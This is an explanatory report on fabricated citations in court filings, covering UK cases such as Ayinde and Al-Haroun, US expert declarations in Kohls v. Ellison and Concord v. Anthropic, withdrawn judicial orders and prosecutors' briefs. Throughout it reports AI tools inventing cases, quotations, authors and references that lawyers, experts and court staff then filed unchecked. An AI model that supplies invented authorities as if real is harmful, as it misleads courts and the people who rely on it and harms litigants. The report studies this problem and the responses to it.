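The grounds cited five cases that do not exist. One was "El Gendi v Camden", cited as [2020] EWHC 2435 (Admin). That neutral citation, a number that identifies a judgment regardless of publisher, belongs to a case about a charity's business rates. The barrister also wrote that the Housing Act requires councils to house people during a review, but the Act says only that they "may".

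The council's solicitor could not find the cases. He wrote to the law centre on 4 February 2025, and again two weeks later to say that they did not exist. The law centre repeatedly asked the barrister for copies but never got any. On 5 March it sent the council a reply drafted by the barrister, dismissing the problem as "cosmetic errors" and refusing to explain it. The solicitor in charge at the law centre had approved the draft after asking only for "I" and "me" to be changed to "we".

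In April, Mr Justice Ritchie ordered the barrister and the law centre to pay the council £2,000 each. The barrister told him she had "dragged and dropped" El Gendi from a list of cases she kept. He rejected this explanation because a case that does not exist could not have come from a collection of real ones, but said he could not determine whether she had used AI.

She continued to deny it at the Hamid hearing in May, although the evening before she had filed a statement saying she might have relied on AI summaries in Google results without realising what they were. The court could not compare this with her list of cases because she had deleted the list on a senior colleague's advice. AI use in *Ayinde* is therefore an inference. The judges pointed to the formulaic prose and to the American spelling "emphasized", which she did not use in her letters.

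The barrister also disclosed that she had cited non-existent cases in a county court matter, again for Haringey Law Centre. Another barrister, who stood in for her on 10 April, had told the judge about the citations. The judge accepted assurances from the barrister who cited the cases and her head of chambers, and did not refer her to the regulator.

### A client's research in Al-Haroun

Hamad Al-Haroun was claiming £89.4 million from Qatar National Bank. He and his solicitor each filed a witness statement supporting an application to overturn an order that gave the bank more time. Mrs Justice Dias dismissed the application and had a judicial assistant check the authorities. The assistant listed 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that do not exist. Many of the real cases did not contain the words attributed to them or support the point they were cited for.

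In this case, the client admitted that the citations came from public AI tools, along with legal search engines and other online sources. His solicitor had relied on this research without checking it, which the solicitor's counsel called "the very last thing any solicitor should do". A barrister had also seen the documents and advised against the application, but had not pointed out that the authorities were false.

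One of the invented decisions was attributed to Dias herself. The High Court took this as a sign of carelessness, because a deliberate attempt to deceive her in this way "was always going to fail".

### Why the court did not begin contempt proceedings

The judges set out what a court can do about false citations:

| Power | What it can mean | Example in the judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Public admonishment | Criticism in a published judgment | Ritchie's criticism of the *Ayinde* lawyers |
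| Costs order | The lawyer pays for the wasted work | £2,000 each in *Ayinde* |
| Striking out | The court rejects the case or appeal | A former solicitor's appeal with 25 non-existent cases (*Bandla*, 2025) |
| Referral to a regulator | Investigation and possible discipline | Both *Ayinde* and *Al-Haroun* |
| Contempt of court | Up to two years in prison | Considered in both cases |
| Referral to the police | Up to life in prison for perverting the course of justice | A barrister jailed for 12 months over a planted fake authority, before AI tools existed |

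The choice of sanction depends partly on whether the lawyer gives an immediate, full and truthful explanation. The court thought a public rebuke would seldom be enough by itself, whereas Judge Castel had counted publicity in the lawyers' favour when he set the fine in *Mata*.

A lawyer is in contempt over false material only if they know that it is false or do not honestly believe that it is true, so negligence is not enough. The solicitor in *Al-Haroun* had not realised that the citations were false, so he did not meet this test.

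The judges in *Ayinde* thought the barrister had either knowingly cited fake cases or used AI and then denied it in a signed statement. Either would be contempt, so they found that the threshold for proceedings was met. This reasoning largely discounts the possibility that she had accidentally used a Google summary, but the court had no evidence that the fake cases had come from one.

The judges still decided against proceedings, partly because contested facts would be hard to settle in a quick hearing. In a case against her alone, they also could not examine whether other people had failed to train and supervise her. She was very junior and apparently working beyond her competence, and she had already faced public criticism and a referral. The judges said this leniency was "not a precedent". They referred her, the law centre's solicitor, and the solicitor and firm in *Al-Haroun* to their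 regulators.

### What the court asked of firm leaders

Lawyers had plenty of warnings before *Ayinde*. The SRA described hallucination in November 2023, and the Bar Council, which represents barristers, issued guidance two months later. The High Court concluded that this guidance "on its own is insufficient" and demanded "practical and effective measures" from firm leaders and regulators to ensure that everyone who provides legal services understands and meets their duties when using AI. It also asked the professional bodies to consider urgently what more they should do.

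The facts of *Ayinde* explain why the court looked beyond the signer. Haringey Law Centre did not check the citations of the barristers it hired, and it had not occurred to its staff that a barrister would cite invented cases. Its chief executive has since told colleagues to check every citation. The barrister in the case said nobody had checked her written work during the second half of her training. Her chambers disputed her account of poor supervision, and the court asked the Bar Standards Board to look into her supervision.

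The court did not specify any measures. This lets a small charity and an international firm choose different methods, but their leaders can't be sure what will satisfy a judge. A firm with no checks won't be questioned until somebody notices a false citation.

*Ayinde* is still stricter than *Johnson v. Dunn*, where the Alabama judge did not sanction Butler Snow, partly because the firm had warned its lawyers. Under *Ayinde*, a firm's leaders must also make sure that lawyers follow the warning.

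### The Upper Tribunal questions supervisors

The Upper Tribunal's immigration chamber, which hears appeals and judicial review claims, has the same Hamid power. In *MS (Bangladesh)*, a barrister's grounds of appeal relied on a case, "Y (China)", that did not exist. He received permission to appeal partly on the point the case was supposed to support. According to Local Government Lawyer's *Barrister referred to Bar Standards Board for using false AI-derived precedent*, the fake was discovered when a judge asked him to turn to the relevant paragraph. The citation belonged to a different case, which did not deal with the point.

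The barrister relied on ChatGPT's output to insist that the case was genuine, according to the immigration law site EIN. Legal Futures' *Barrister referred to BSB for misleading tribunal with ChatGPT* reports that the tribunal referred him to his regulator but ruled out contempt because he had not known that ChatGPT could produce false authorities. In October 2025, *Barrister risks disciplinary action over citing 'entirely fictitious' AI-generated cases* (Robbie, 2025) reported that another immigration barrister faced possible discipline.

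In *UK v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2026), where "UK" stands for an anonymous appellant, the Upper Tribunal carried out the inquiry into supervision promised in *Ayinde*. The decision, issued in November 2025, dealt with two firms. One of them, City Law Practice, had filed a claim containing four false or wrongly cited authorities less than three weeks after *Ayinde*. The solicitor responsible was also the firm's compliance officer. He said that a part-time trainee had written the grounds, and revealed under questioning that the trainee was his brother.

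The judges asked who had worked on the claim, how many other files might be affected and what staff knew about AI. The solicitor said that staff had no way to use AI at the firm, and the judges replied that anyone with Google has access to it. He offered them a spreadsheet that supposedly recorded who had worked on each case, but it had no entry for this one. The judges referred him to the SRA.

The tribunal also held that a supervisor who misses a junior colleague's false citation is likely to be more culpable than a lawyer who fails to check their own work. Both let down the client and the tribunal, but the supervisor also fails to train the junior.

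The second firm's adviser had cited a non-existent case called "Horleston". He first denied any use of AI, then guessed that he had clicked on Google's "AI Mode" by accident. When the judges tried Google's AI, it named appeal judges who had supposedly decided "Horleston", and the names changed when the question was reworded. This makes the kind of accident suggested in *Ayinde* more believable, but does not show that it happened there. The tribunal made no referral because the adviser had reported himself to two regulators the day before the hearing.

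### A statement of truth about every authority

Despite the publicity around *Ayinde*, the Upper Tribunal saw "a considerable increase" in fictitious authorities in the second half of 2025. It responded by changing its claim form for judicial review. A legal representative must now confirm, in a signed statement of truth, that every cited authority:

- exists
- can be found using the citation given
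- supports the proposition for which it is cited.

The statement applies whether or not anyone used AI. It requires more than Ontario's certificate, which covers only authenticity. Anyone who signs it when the cited authorities are false should ordinarily expect a referral. But it binds only legal representatives, and the tribunal had yet to amend its other forms.

Judges have also made mistakes in referring to cases, and some of these can be found only by reading the source. The High Court's pre-hearing order, *Alharoun -v- Qatar National Bank; and Ayinde -v- London Borough of Hackney* (2025), names Hackney instead of Haringey. An Upper Tribunal judge repeated the mistake when he told City Law Practice to read *Ayinde*, but he gave the right neutral citation, so the solicitors could still find it. The *Ayinde* judgment also describes the $5,000 in *Mata* as a separate fine for each lawyer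 and for the firm. It was a joint penalty, which a reader would learn only by opening Judge Castel's order.

### The regulators and the Civil Justice Council

The harshest disciplinary outcome so far came in an unusual case. Rose (2026), in *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*, reports that the Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal struck off a registered foreign lawyer who had used misleading AI-generated quotes and citations in his own defence. Because he was already facing disciplinary proceedings, his case is weak evidence of what a first offender can expect. In August 2026 the SRA was investigating possible AI misuse by other solicitors and had warned about poor supervision, according to Dino (2026), in *UK Solicitors Regulation Authority investigates potential AI misuse by solicitors*.

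The Civil Justice Council, which advises on the civil courts in England and Wales, has been considering whether lawyers need new rules on AI. In its interim report, *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents* (2026), a working group proposed declarations for some uses of AI but none for tasks such as transcription and spell checking. The group was mainly concerned about evidence, and lawyers would have to declare that AI had not generated the content of trial witness statements, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Civil Justice Council publishes consultation on use of AI*.

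Most false citations appear in written legal arguments. According to the law firm Stephenson Harwood, the working group suggested that existing professional duties may be enough for these. That would leave the civil courts without a statement like the Upper Tribunal's. The proposed declaration would not have covered the witness statements in *Al-Haroun* either, because they supported an application before trial. In *Civil Justice Council signals pragmatic approach to AI in court documents*, Weightmans expected the final report later in 2026.

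### Whether firms changed their practice

The best count of British cases is by Matthew Lee, a barrister, who knew of two or three in February 2025. His count had reached 76 by 3 September 2026 (Lee, 2026, *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*) and 100 eight weeks later (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). These totals include suspected and disputed cases and partly reflect how quickly Lee finds and adds decisions, so, like the Canadian totals, they cannot be used to isolate the effect of any one measure.

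In Lee's provisional breakdown, 64% of the entries involve people or companies without a lawyer, or lawyers representing themselves, and 18% involve lawyers or law-firm teams. The rest are mixed or unclear. Even perfect supervision in every firm would leave about two-thirds of the entries unaffected. Courts have to use other penalties for self-represented litigants. *Taiwo v Homelets of Bath Ltd*, by the law firm CMS, describes a High Court case in which the judge restricted a litigant's further applications and imposed heavy costs after persistent hopeless applications and false citations.

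False citations by lawyers have continued at organisations with far more resources than a small immigration practice. LawFuel's *BigLaw AI Blunder* (2026) reports that the international firm Pinsent Masons and three of its solicitors faced a referral to the SRA in May 2026. Two months later, it emerged that the Crown Prosecution Service had cited two fake cases in the High Court, according to LawFuel's *Prosecution Lawyers to Apologise for Robot-Written Legal Submissions* (2026).

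Lawyers' responses after a false citation comes to light show more sign of change. Ritchie had criticised the *Ayinde* lawyers for not reporting themselves. Pinsent Masons and the adviser who cited "Horleston" both did. *AI poses "existential threat" to immigration cases, tribunal warns* (Rose, 2026) reports that two people also referred themselves at an East London firm that had used AI to write grounds of appeal and a skeleton argument (a written outline of a party's case). Self-reporting may save a court some work, but it happens after the false citation has reached the judge.

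## Expert declarations in Kohls v. Ellison and Concord v. Anthropic

The false citations in *Al-Haroun* appeared in witness statements but referred to court cases, which a judge can look up. Expert evidence usually cites scientific studies to support claims of fact, such as how a faked video affects voters or how large a sample must be. A judge who discovers an invented case can work out the law from real ones, but few judges know enough psychology or statistics to do the same when a study is invented. They depend on the expert to have read the research and reported it accurately.

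In US federal courts, experts often give written evidence in a declaration, which they sign under penalty of perjury. Perjury requires a deliberate lie, so an honest mistake is not a crime, but it can still make a judge doubt the rest of what the expert swore to. In 2025, one federal court excluded an expert's entire declaration over false references, and another struck a single paragraph from a different expert's declaration.

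### Placeholder notes in Kohls v. Ellison

Minnesota restricts the spread of deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) meant to harm a political candidate or influence an election. Two plaintiffs challenged the law on free speech grounds and asked for a preliminary injunction to block its enforcement while the case continued. The state's attorney general defended the law with declarations from two professors. One, an expert on misinformation at Stanford, cited two articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third.

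The professor had used OpenAI's GPT-4o to help draft the declaration. He said he had left placeholder notes where he meant to add references, and that the model had treated these notes as requests to supply them. He did not check the references before signing.

The plaintiffs' lawyers found the false citations. In a filing by the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute (2024), they called the expert's account "self-refuting" because he also claimed to have edited the declaration extensively. In her 10 January 2025 *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs' Motion to Exclude*, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota called his explanation plausible and accepted that he had not cited fake sources on purpose.

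She excluded the whole declaration anyway. Evidence rules are looser at the injunction stage than at trial, so she mainly considered whether the witness was competent and credible. She wrote that citing fake sources in a sworn document "shatters his credibility with this Court". She was troubled that he normally used software to check the references in his academic articles but had not done so for a court.

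The professor stood by all his claims, including the ones with invented sources. Provinzino replied that even if the claims were accurate, he had still sworn to a declaration with fake citations. The attorney general asked to file a corrected version, 26 days after the deadline. Provinzino denied the request as moot because she had already decided not to consider the professor's testimony, and better references could not change that. The professor and the attorney general were praised for admitting the error promptly but gained little else from it, unlike many of the lawyers in Feldman's sample.

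The attorney general's office said it had not known about the fake citations, and the judge believed it. But she suggested that a reasonable inquiry under Rule 11 may now include asking witnesses whether they used AI to draft their declarations and how they checked the result.

### A real article under the wrong name in Concord v. Anthropic

In *Concord v. Anthropic*, music publishers are suing the AI company Anthropic over song lyrics. They wanted records of users' conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude. The court ordered Anthropic to hand over a random sample, and the two sides disagreed about its size. Anthropic supported its proposal with a declaration from one of its data scientists.

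The calculation assumed that about 6 in every 100,000 records would concern lyrics. The dispute was over the relative margin of error. With a margin of 25%, an estimate of 6 could be too high or too low by 1.5. The standard formula for the number of records needed is:

n = z²(1 − p) / (pε²)

Here z is 1.96 for 95% confidence, p is the expected share (0.00006), and ε is the relative margin of error. Because ε is squared, halving it requires four times as many records.

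| Relative margin of error | Records needed | Who chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | About 1 million | Anthropic |
| 11.3% | About 5 million | The court |
| 5% | About 25 million | The publishers |

Paragraph 9 of the declaration defended the 25% margin and cited an article in *The American Statistician*. A lawyer at Latham & Watkins, Anthropic's law firm, had found the article with a Google search. In *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, Dukanovic (2025), one of the firm's lawyers, explained that she had then given Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation. Claude returned the right journal, year and link, but the wrong title and authors.

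The firm's reviewers opened the link, confirmed that the article supported the paragraph and corrected the volume and page numbers. They did not notice that the title and authors were wrong, an error they could have found by comparing two lines of text. They also missed a wrong title for another source and an extra word in the name of the organisation behind a third.

The publishers wanted the court to strike the entire declaration, as in *Kohls*. In Concord Music Group's *Publishers' Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), they also argued that the real article did not support the data scientist. Anthropic had called a 25% margin "widely accepted", but the article recommends margins from 10% to 50%. That range makes 25% a reasonable choice but does not show that it is widely accepted.

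### Why the second court was milder

Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck only paragraph 9 of the expert declaration. Her *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (N.D. Cal. 2025) called the false reference "a plain and simple AI hallucination" but distinguished *Kohls* because the cited article existed, the link worked and a person had found it. The lawyers had used AI to format a reference, not to replace anyone's judgment about the evidence.

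The practical reason to treat a misattributed citation more leniently than a fabricated one is that the claim still has a source after the citation is corrected. In *Concord*, correcting the title and authors would have left the article supporting the same claim. In *Kohls*, if the Stanford professor had deleted his two citations to nonexistent articles, the claims they supported would have had no source.

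A real source with an incorrect citation can look invented at first. Searching for the title cited in *Concord* would have found nothing, and the publishers initially told the court that the article did not exist. Only the link showed that it did. A party accused of inventing a source should therefore produce it immediately, and a judge should allow time for that, as van Keulen did. *Kohls* involved both fabrication and a real article cited with the wrong authors, but Provinzino did not say how she would have treated the second error alone.

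Van Keulen still considered the error serious. She doubted that a manual citation check would have missed a completely different title. Another judge in the case had a standing order requiring the lead trial lawyer to certify that they had personally checked the accuracy of AI-generated content, and nobody had done so. Van Keulen also wrote that the error undermined the credibility of the whole declaration, and she took this into account when setting the sample size.

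It is unclear how much the incorrect reference hurt Anthropic. The company had to produce five times as many records as it had proposed, but only a fifth of what the publishers wanted. Both sides' experts had accepted margins of error between 10% and 25% at the hearing, so the judge might have chosen a similar figure even if the reference had been correct.

### What proposed Rule 707 would require

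Federal Rule of Evidence 702 already requires expert testimony to help the judge or jury, rest on sufficient facts or data, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. An expert who uses AI to reach a conclusion has to meet these requirements too.

The rule is less clear when a party offers AI output without an expert. For example, an employee might run a facial recognition program and report a match without knowing how the program works. An expert who testified to the same match would have to show that the method was reliable, but the employee might not have to.

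Proposed Rule 707 would close this gap by applying the four requirements of Rule 702 to the output itself. The advisory committee that drafts federal evidence rules published a version covering "machine-generated evidence" in August 2025, then revised it in May 2026. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out the main changes:

- The rule would cover only "artificial intelligence", because most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad.
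- The party offering the evidence would ordinarily need an expert to explain how the system produced it reliably. In exceptional circumstances, a judge could accept other proof, such as tests showing a low error rate.
- That party would have to give the other side reasonable notice.

Rule 707 would not have caught the error in either case. Both declarations came from experts, and the rule applies only when there is no expert. The revised draft also covers only evidence at trial, whereas *Kohls* was at the injunction stage and *Concord* concerned the exchange of evidence before trial. The draft does not require anyone to check whether a cited study exists.

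The same committee's working draft on deepfakes, Rule 901(c), would not have helped either. It concerns evidence that is not what a party says it is, such as a faked recording. But the Stanford professor's declaration was his own, and only some of its references were fake.

### Federal rulemaking in late 2026

The committee had voted 8 to 1 to publish Rule 707, with the Department of Justice opposed, according to Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. The department argued that Rule 702 was sufficient and that the new rule addressed a speculative problem. A trial lawyers' association feared that the rule would make it harder to use routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Others worried that poorer litigants could not afford the necessary experts. On the other side, the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association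 said parties were already presenting AI output without experts, especially in criminal cases.

In May 2026 the committee decided not to send the revised rule out for comment until it had consulted technology experts. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that no version could take effect for more than three years. The federal judiciary's next set of proposed amendments, published in August, did not include Rule 707. The committee scheduled a symposium for October to consider whether it needed either Rule 707 or the deepfake rule, according to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project.

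Ontario was moving faster. Its Civil Rules Committee had drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to release the text in November, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

In another federal proposal, Judge Barksdale of the Middle District of Florida suggested amending Rule 11 to make signers certify that their legal authorities exist, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Federal Judge Proposes Rule 11 Amendment to Address Generative AI*. The Law Reporters' *US Judge Urges Nationwide Rule to Curb Fake AI-generated Case Citations* said that the committee on civil rules would probably consider it in October. But journal articles are not legal authorities, so this certificate would not have covered the references in *Kohls* or *Concord*. Florida's state rule has the same gap. A rule for expert evidence would have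 to cover studies and other sources, and would work best if the expert signed the certificate, since the expert is supposed to have read them.

### Exclusion as a remedy

Excluding evidence protects the court immediately, because the judge no longer relies on evidence from a witness who may have been careless elsewhere. A judge can also exclude evidence for errors that a Rule 11 fine would not cover, such as when the witness did not sign the filing or, as in *Concord*, when the error occurs in a dispute over the exchange of evidence.

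Excluding an expert's declaration deprives the client of evidence even if the client did nothing wrong. The loss in *Kohls* was small because Provinzino admitted the other professor's declaration, which addressed many of the same issues. She then denied the injunction because the only plaintiff entitled to sue had not shown the necessary harm, as Mealey's reported in *Judge Excludes Expert Over AI Fabrications, Denies Injunction Of Deepfake Law* (2025). The state therefore won the motion without its excluded expert. But a patient suing a hospital might have only one medical expert, and losing that expert could end the case.

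Striking one paragraph is more proportionate when the error is limited to a single reference and the source is real. It makes less sense when an expert has invented sources, because the judge cannot easily tell which other statements the expert failed to check. Even then, a court could keep accurate evidence in the case and still penalise the error by accepting a corrected declaration and making the party that filed the first one pay for the other side's extra work. Provinzino's approach gives lawyers a stronger reason to check an expert's references before filing, since they cannot count on a chance to fix them later.

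Courts have also disregarded AI-generated material from people who are not experts. In *Lepp v. Mallett*, the judge refused to consider the plaintiff's ChatGPT report and denied her motion, according to Charlotin. The non-existent case cited without penalty in *Gharavi v. Google* also appeared in a declaration.

The publishers in *Concord* raised the false reference four months after the *Kohls* ruling, which had not prevented the error at Latham & Watkins, the large firm representing Anthropic. The ruling's main lesson, that experts should not let AI supply their sources, would not have helped much, because Anthropic's lawyers had found the article themselves. They needed to compare the finished citation with the article's first page. The firm told the court that it had since added several levels of review.

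## Fabricated citations in judges' orders and prosecutors' filings

In 2025, false citations and quotations also appeared in rulings by judges, who decide what happens when a lawyer or an expert cites something that does not exist. Two federal judges withdrew orders that their staff had prepared with AI, and a Georgia appeals court overturned a divorce ruling that relied on invented cases. Prosecutors and other government lawyers have also filed false citations, sometimes in cases that decide whether a person stays in jail.

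### The orders withdrawn in New Jersey and Mississippi

On 30 June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in *In re CorMedix Securities Litigation*, in which investors accuse a company of lying about one of its drugs. Three weeks later, a lawyer for the defendants wrote to him about errors in the opinion, and Neals withdrew it. ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes* reports that the letter listed three cases whose outcomes and holdings Neals had misstated, and that the complaints about the opinion did not mention AI. One of the three, *Dang v. Amarin*, is a real 2024 decision, so checking whether it existed would not have exposed the error.

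The Mississippi order also contained invented facts. On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate temporarily blocked a state law that restricts diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and colleges. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists the errors that the federal appeals court later identified. The order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been parties to the case and attributed four phrases to the law that do not appear in it. It also cited declarations from four people who, the appeals court wrote, "may not even exist".

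The state's lawyers reported errors two days after the order, and Wingate replaced it with a corrected version, also dated 20 July. The corrected version still cited a case that does not exist. When the state asked him to put the original back on the public docket, he refused and called the mistakes "clerical".

On 6 October, Senator Grassley (2025), who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, sent letters to Wingate and Neals about the errors. The judges replied through the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts. Neals (2025) blamed a law school intern who had used ChatGPT without permission. Wingate (2025) said that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, as a "foundational drafting assistant".

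| | Neals, New Jersey | Wingate, Mississippi |
|---|---|---|
| Who used AI | A law school intern | A law clerk |
| Tool | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
| Stated purpose | Legal research | Bringing together public information from the docket |
| How the errors came to light | A letter from the defendants' lawyer | A motion from the state's lawyers |
| Changes in chambers | A written ban on AI for research and drafting, and a stricter review of opinions | A second clerk reviews every draft, and staff attach printed copies of all cited cases |

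Both judges admitted that their staff had used AI, and said that somebody had mistakenly put an early draft on the docket before the usual review. Nobody questioned them about this under oath, and the appeals court relied on Wingate's own account. His explanation is also incomplete, because a draft posted too early could account for the first order but not for the non-existent case in the version that replaced it.

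### What the new chambers rules can catch

Wingate's requirement to print every cited case from Westlaw is a good way to catch invented cases, because a clerk cannot print a case that does not exist. It also gives whoever reviews the draft the text of each case, which makes it easier to check whether the case supports the draft's claims. It would not have caught the invented plaintiffs or declarations, which the second clerk could find only by comparing the draft with the case file.

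Neals had already banned AI, but only verbally. The intern broke both that ban and the law school's policy. Writing the rule down makes it harder for staff to say they did not know about it, but they can still use AI without telling anyone. The review of opinions is the more useful safeguard because it can catch a false citation whatever its source. Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that other judges and law professors disagreed with Neals's ban and thought courts had more to gain from embracing the technology.

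Both chambers already had several levels of review, including citation-checking software, but neither draft went through that review before being posted. Adding another reviewer will not help if a clerk can still post a draft that nobody has reviewed. The simplest remedy would be to have someone confirm that review is complete before an order goes on the docket. Wingate's printed cases could serve as that confirmation if staff refused to post any order without them.

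### Guidance for courts

The federal courts issued interim guidance on AI on 31 July 2025, after both orders had been issued. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) told Grassley that the guidance recommends independently verifying everything AI produces, cautions against letting AI decide cases, and asks users to consider whether to disclose their use of AI. But these are suggestions, and judges still set the rules in their own chambers. Grassley called for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent" policies, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*.

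Rule 10.430 of the California Rules of Court requires any state court that allows generative AI to adopt a policy on its use. The policy must require users to take reasonable steps to verify the output. It applies to everything court staff do with AI, but to judges only when they are not deciding cases.

No results have been published for any of these policies. The Administrative Office said it does not systematically track even the cases in which judges take action over AI in lawyers' filings.

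### Invented cases in a Georgia divorce

Unlike in the two federal cases, where the errors began in the judge's chambers, the errors in *Shahid v. Esaam* came from one of the parties. After a divorce in Georgia, the wife asked the trial court to reopen the case, arguing that her husband had not properly notified her of it. The husband's lawyer cited fictitious cases in opposing her request, and the court ruled against her. *Georgia court confronts lawyers' apparent use of AI* (Freed, 2025) reports that two of those citations ended up in the court's order.

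American trial judges often ask a lawyer to draft a proposed order, which the judge can edit or simply sign. This saves time, but a false citation can pass from a lawyer's brief into a ruling without anyone at the court looking it up. Once the judge signs, the citation carries the court's authority, so later readers have less reason to doubt it.

The Georgia Court of Appeals overturned the order on 30 June 2025. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Judge Watkins (2025) sent the case back for a new hearing and penalized the husband's lawyer for a frivolous motion. The wife got her hearing only because she appealed. A litigant without the time or money to appeal would have been left with a ruling based on nonexistent law.

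Eleven days later, a trial judge in Fulton County, Georgia, issued a rule that would apply to this situation. *Standing Order Regarding Use of Artificial Intelligence and Certification of Citations* (Schwall, 2025) covers proposed orders as well as briefs, whether they come from lawyers or self-represented litigants. Including proposed orders is sensible because a false citation does more damage in an order than in a brief. The judge or a clerk should still look up the cases before the judge signs.

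### Who can sanction a judge

Federal courts used Rule 11 to fine the lawyers in *Mata* and later cases, but the rule does not apply to a judge who signs an order. Anyone can file a misconduct complaint against a federal judge with the chief judge of the circuit, and a council of judges can then reprimand the judge or temporarily stop sending them new cases. A complaint that only disputes a ruling will fail, because rulings must be challenged on appeal. Only Congress can remove a federal judge, through impeachment.

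ABA Journal reported that Bruce Green, a professor of legal ethics, thought a judge could face sanctions for errors like those in *CorMedix*, because ethics rules require judges to work competently and diligently. In a speech the Senate Judiciary Committee published as *Grassley Calls on the Federal Judiciary to Formally Regulate AI Use*, Senator Grassley said judges could not excuse the errors by blaming their staff, just as a lawyer cannot excuse a bad brief by blaming a paralegal. The comparison is fair about responsibility, but judges and lawyers have faced different consequences. Lawyers have paid fines and lost the right to appear in court over errors no worse than those in the Mississippi order.

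The strongest response to that order came on 22 October 2026, 15 months after Wingate signed it. The Fifth Circuit vacated a longer-lasting injunction he had since issued against the same law and ordered the district's chief judge to reassign the case. The court criticised his "extraordinarily grave errors", according to Law360's *'Grave Errors'*. It imposed no sanction and did not decide whether the law is constitutional.

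Arrington (2026) reports in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* that the state can now enforce the law while the case continues. The teachers, students and others who challenged the law therefore lost their protection, although they had not written the false material. The fabrications were probably only part of the reason, because the majority also thought Wingate had misread Supreme Court decisions.

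In New Jersey, the parties needed only one letter to get the errors corrected quickly. In Mississippi, they got some errors removed within three days, but the invented case remained. The news site Mississippi Today questioned that case in July 2025, yet the citation was still in the order when the appeals court reviewed it. Grassley used his position as a senator to get an explanation that the state's lawyers had failed to get, but only the appeal changed the outcome of the case.

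Wingate had taken the original order off the public docket, and the appeals judges could read it only because the state happened to have attached a copy to a later motion. Both judges who issued flawed orders said they removed them so that nobody would cite them. A court could instead leave such an order on the docket with a prominent notice that it has been withdrawn, which would serve the same purpose and let anyone see what went wrong.

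### A district attorney's filings in California

A false citation from a prosecutor can help keep someone in jail. Kyle Kjoller was in custody awaiting trial in Nevada County, California, when he asked an appeals court to rule his detention unlawful. The district attorney's office filed a response that cited eight cases, three of them fabricated, according to Jenner & Block's *California Courts Send Clear Message*. Civil Rights Corps, a nonprofit that represented Kjoller and so is not a neutral source, adds in *Holding Prosecutors Accountable for Using Erroneous Legal Citations* that the response relied on an irrelevant part of the state constitution to justify holding him.

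Kjoller's lawyers found serious errors in three other briefs from the same office. The district attorney admitted that AI had been used for one of the four briefs, ABA Journal reported. But the office said the prosecutor in Kjoller's case had been rushing and had confused real cases open in several browser tabs, according to the Daily Journal's *Prosecutor accused of AI hallucinations in habeas brief*. AI use in that brief remains an inference, but confusion between tabs is a poor explanation for a case that does not exist, even though it could put the wrong name on a real one.

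The appeals court refused to look into sanctions. In January 2026 the California Supreme Court ordered it to reconsider and to make the district attorney's office explain why it should not be sanctioned, Government Technology reported. The order did not decide whether anyone had committed misconduct, so Jenner & Block's description of it as a turning point for California courts seems too strong. By then Kjoller had been convicted of several firearms offences. The disputed brief concerned his detention before trial, so its errors do not show that the conviction was wrong.

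Criminal defendants are badly placed to catch such errors. Kjoller's lawyers told the Supreme Court that the county's public defender, who represents most defendants there, has less than half the district attorney's budget and cannot check every case the prosecutors cite. They said the local trial judges were also overburdened. If both claims are right, a false citation in a routine bail dispute has a good chance of going unnoticed.

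### Government lawyers at the Justice Department

Federal prosecutors' offices also defend the government in civil cases, such as *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), a challenge in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of North Carolina over which medicines a military health plan covers. A lawyer in the local U.S. Attorney's Office filed a brief that cited three real appeals decisions for quotations and rulings they do not contain. One citation pointed to page 296 of a decision that ends on page 295. The plaintiff noticed the problems and told the court.

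The lawyer first said he had filed an unfinished draft by mistake, much as the two federal judges had said of their orders. Unlike them, he had to answer questions under oath. He admitted using AI only when Magistrate Judge Robert Numbers took him through the errors. He said he had panicked on 22 December 2025 after accidentally saving another document over his draft. Numbers did not believe this, because the brief was not due until 30 December and the lawyer filed it on 23 December.

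Numbers wrote that the conduct would ordinarily justify a serious sanction, but he imposed only a public reprimand because the lawyer had already lost his job after 17 years in the office and received a great deal of bad publicity. He considered the lost income a heavier burden than the usual fine. He also counted the publicity towards the punishment, which Judge Manasco had refused to do in *Johnson*. Even so, he ended his order by urging other courts to move beyond reprimands.

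In a memo before the hearing, the U.S. Attorney also told staff to "personally verify each quote or proposition with your eyes" and required every attorney to take two courses on professional conduct. Checking quotes and propositions goes further than checking that cases exist, a test that all three decisions in *Fivehouse* would have passed.

In November 2026 the Justice Department's ethics office disclosed misconduct findings against two unnamed lawyers over their use of AI. According to ABA Journal's *2 DOJ lawyers face potential discipline over AI use* (2026), one had made misleading statements to a judge about AI errors in a filing, and the other had given confidential documents to a public AI platform. The first account closely matches *Fivehouse*. Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* reports that the ethics office found a knowing and intentional breach of the duty of candour.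 Both cases went to an internal unit that can refer lawyers to state bar authorities, so neither had yet received final discipline.

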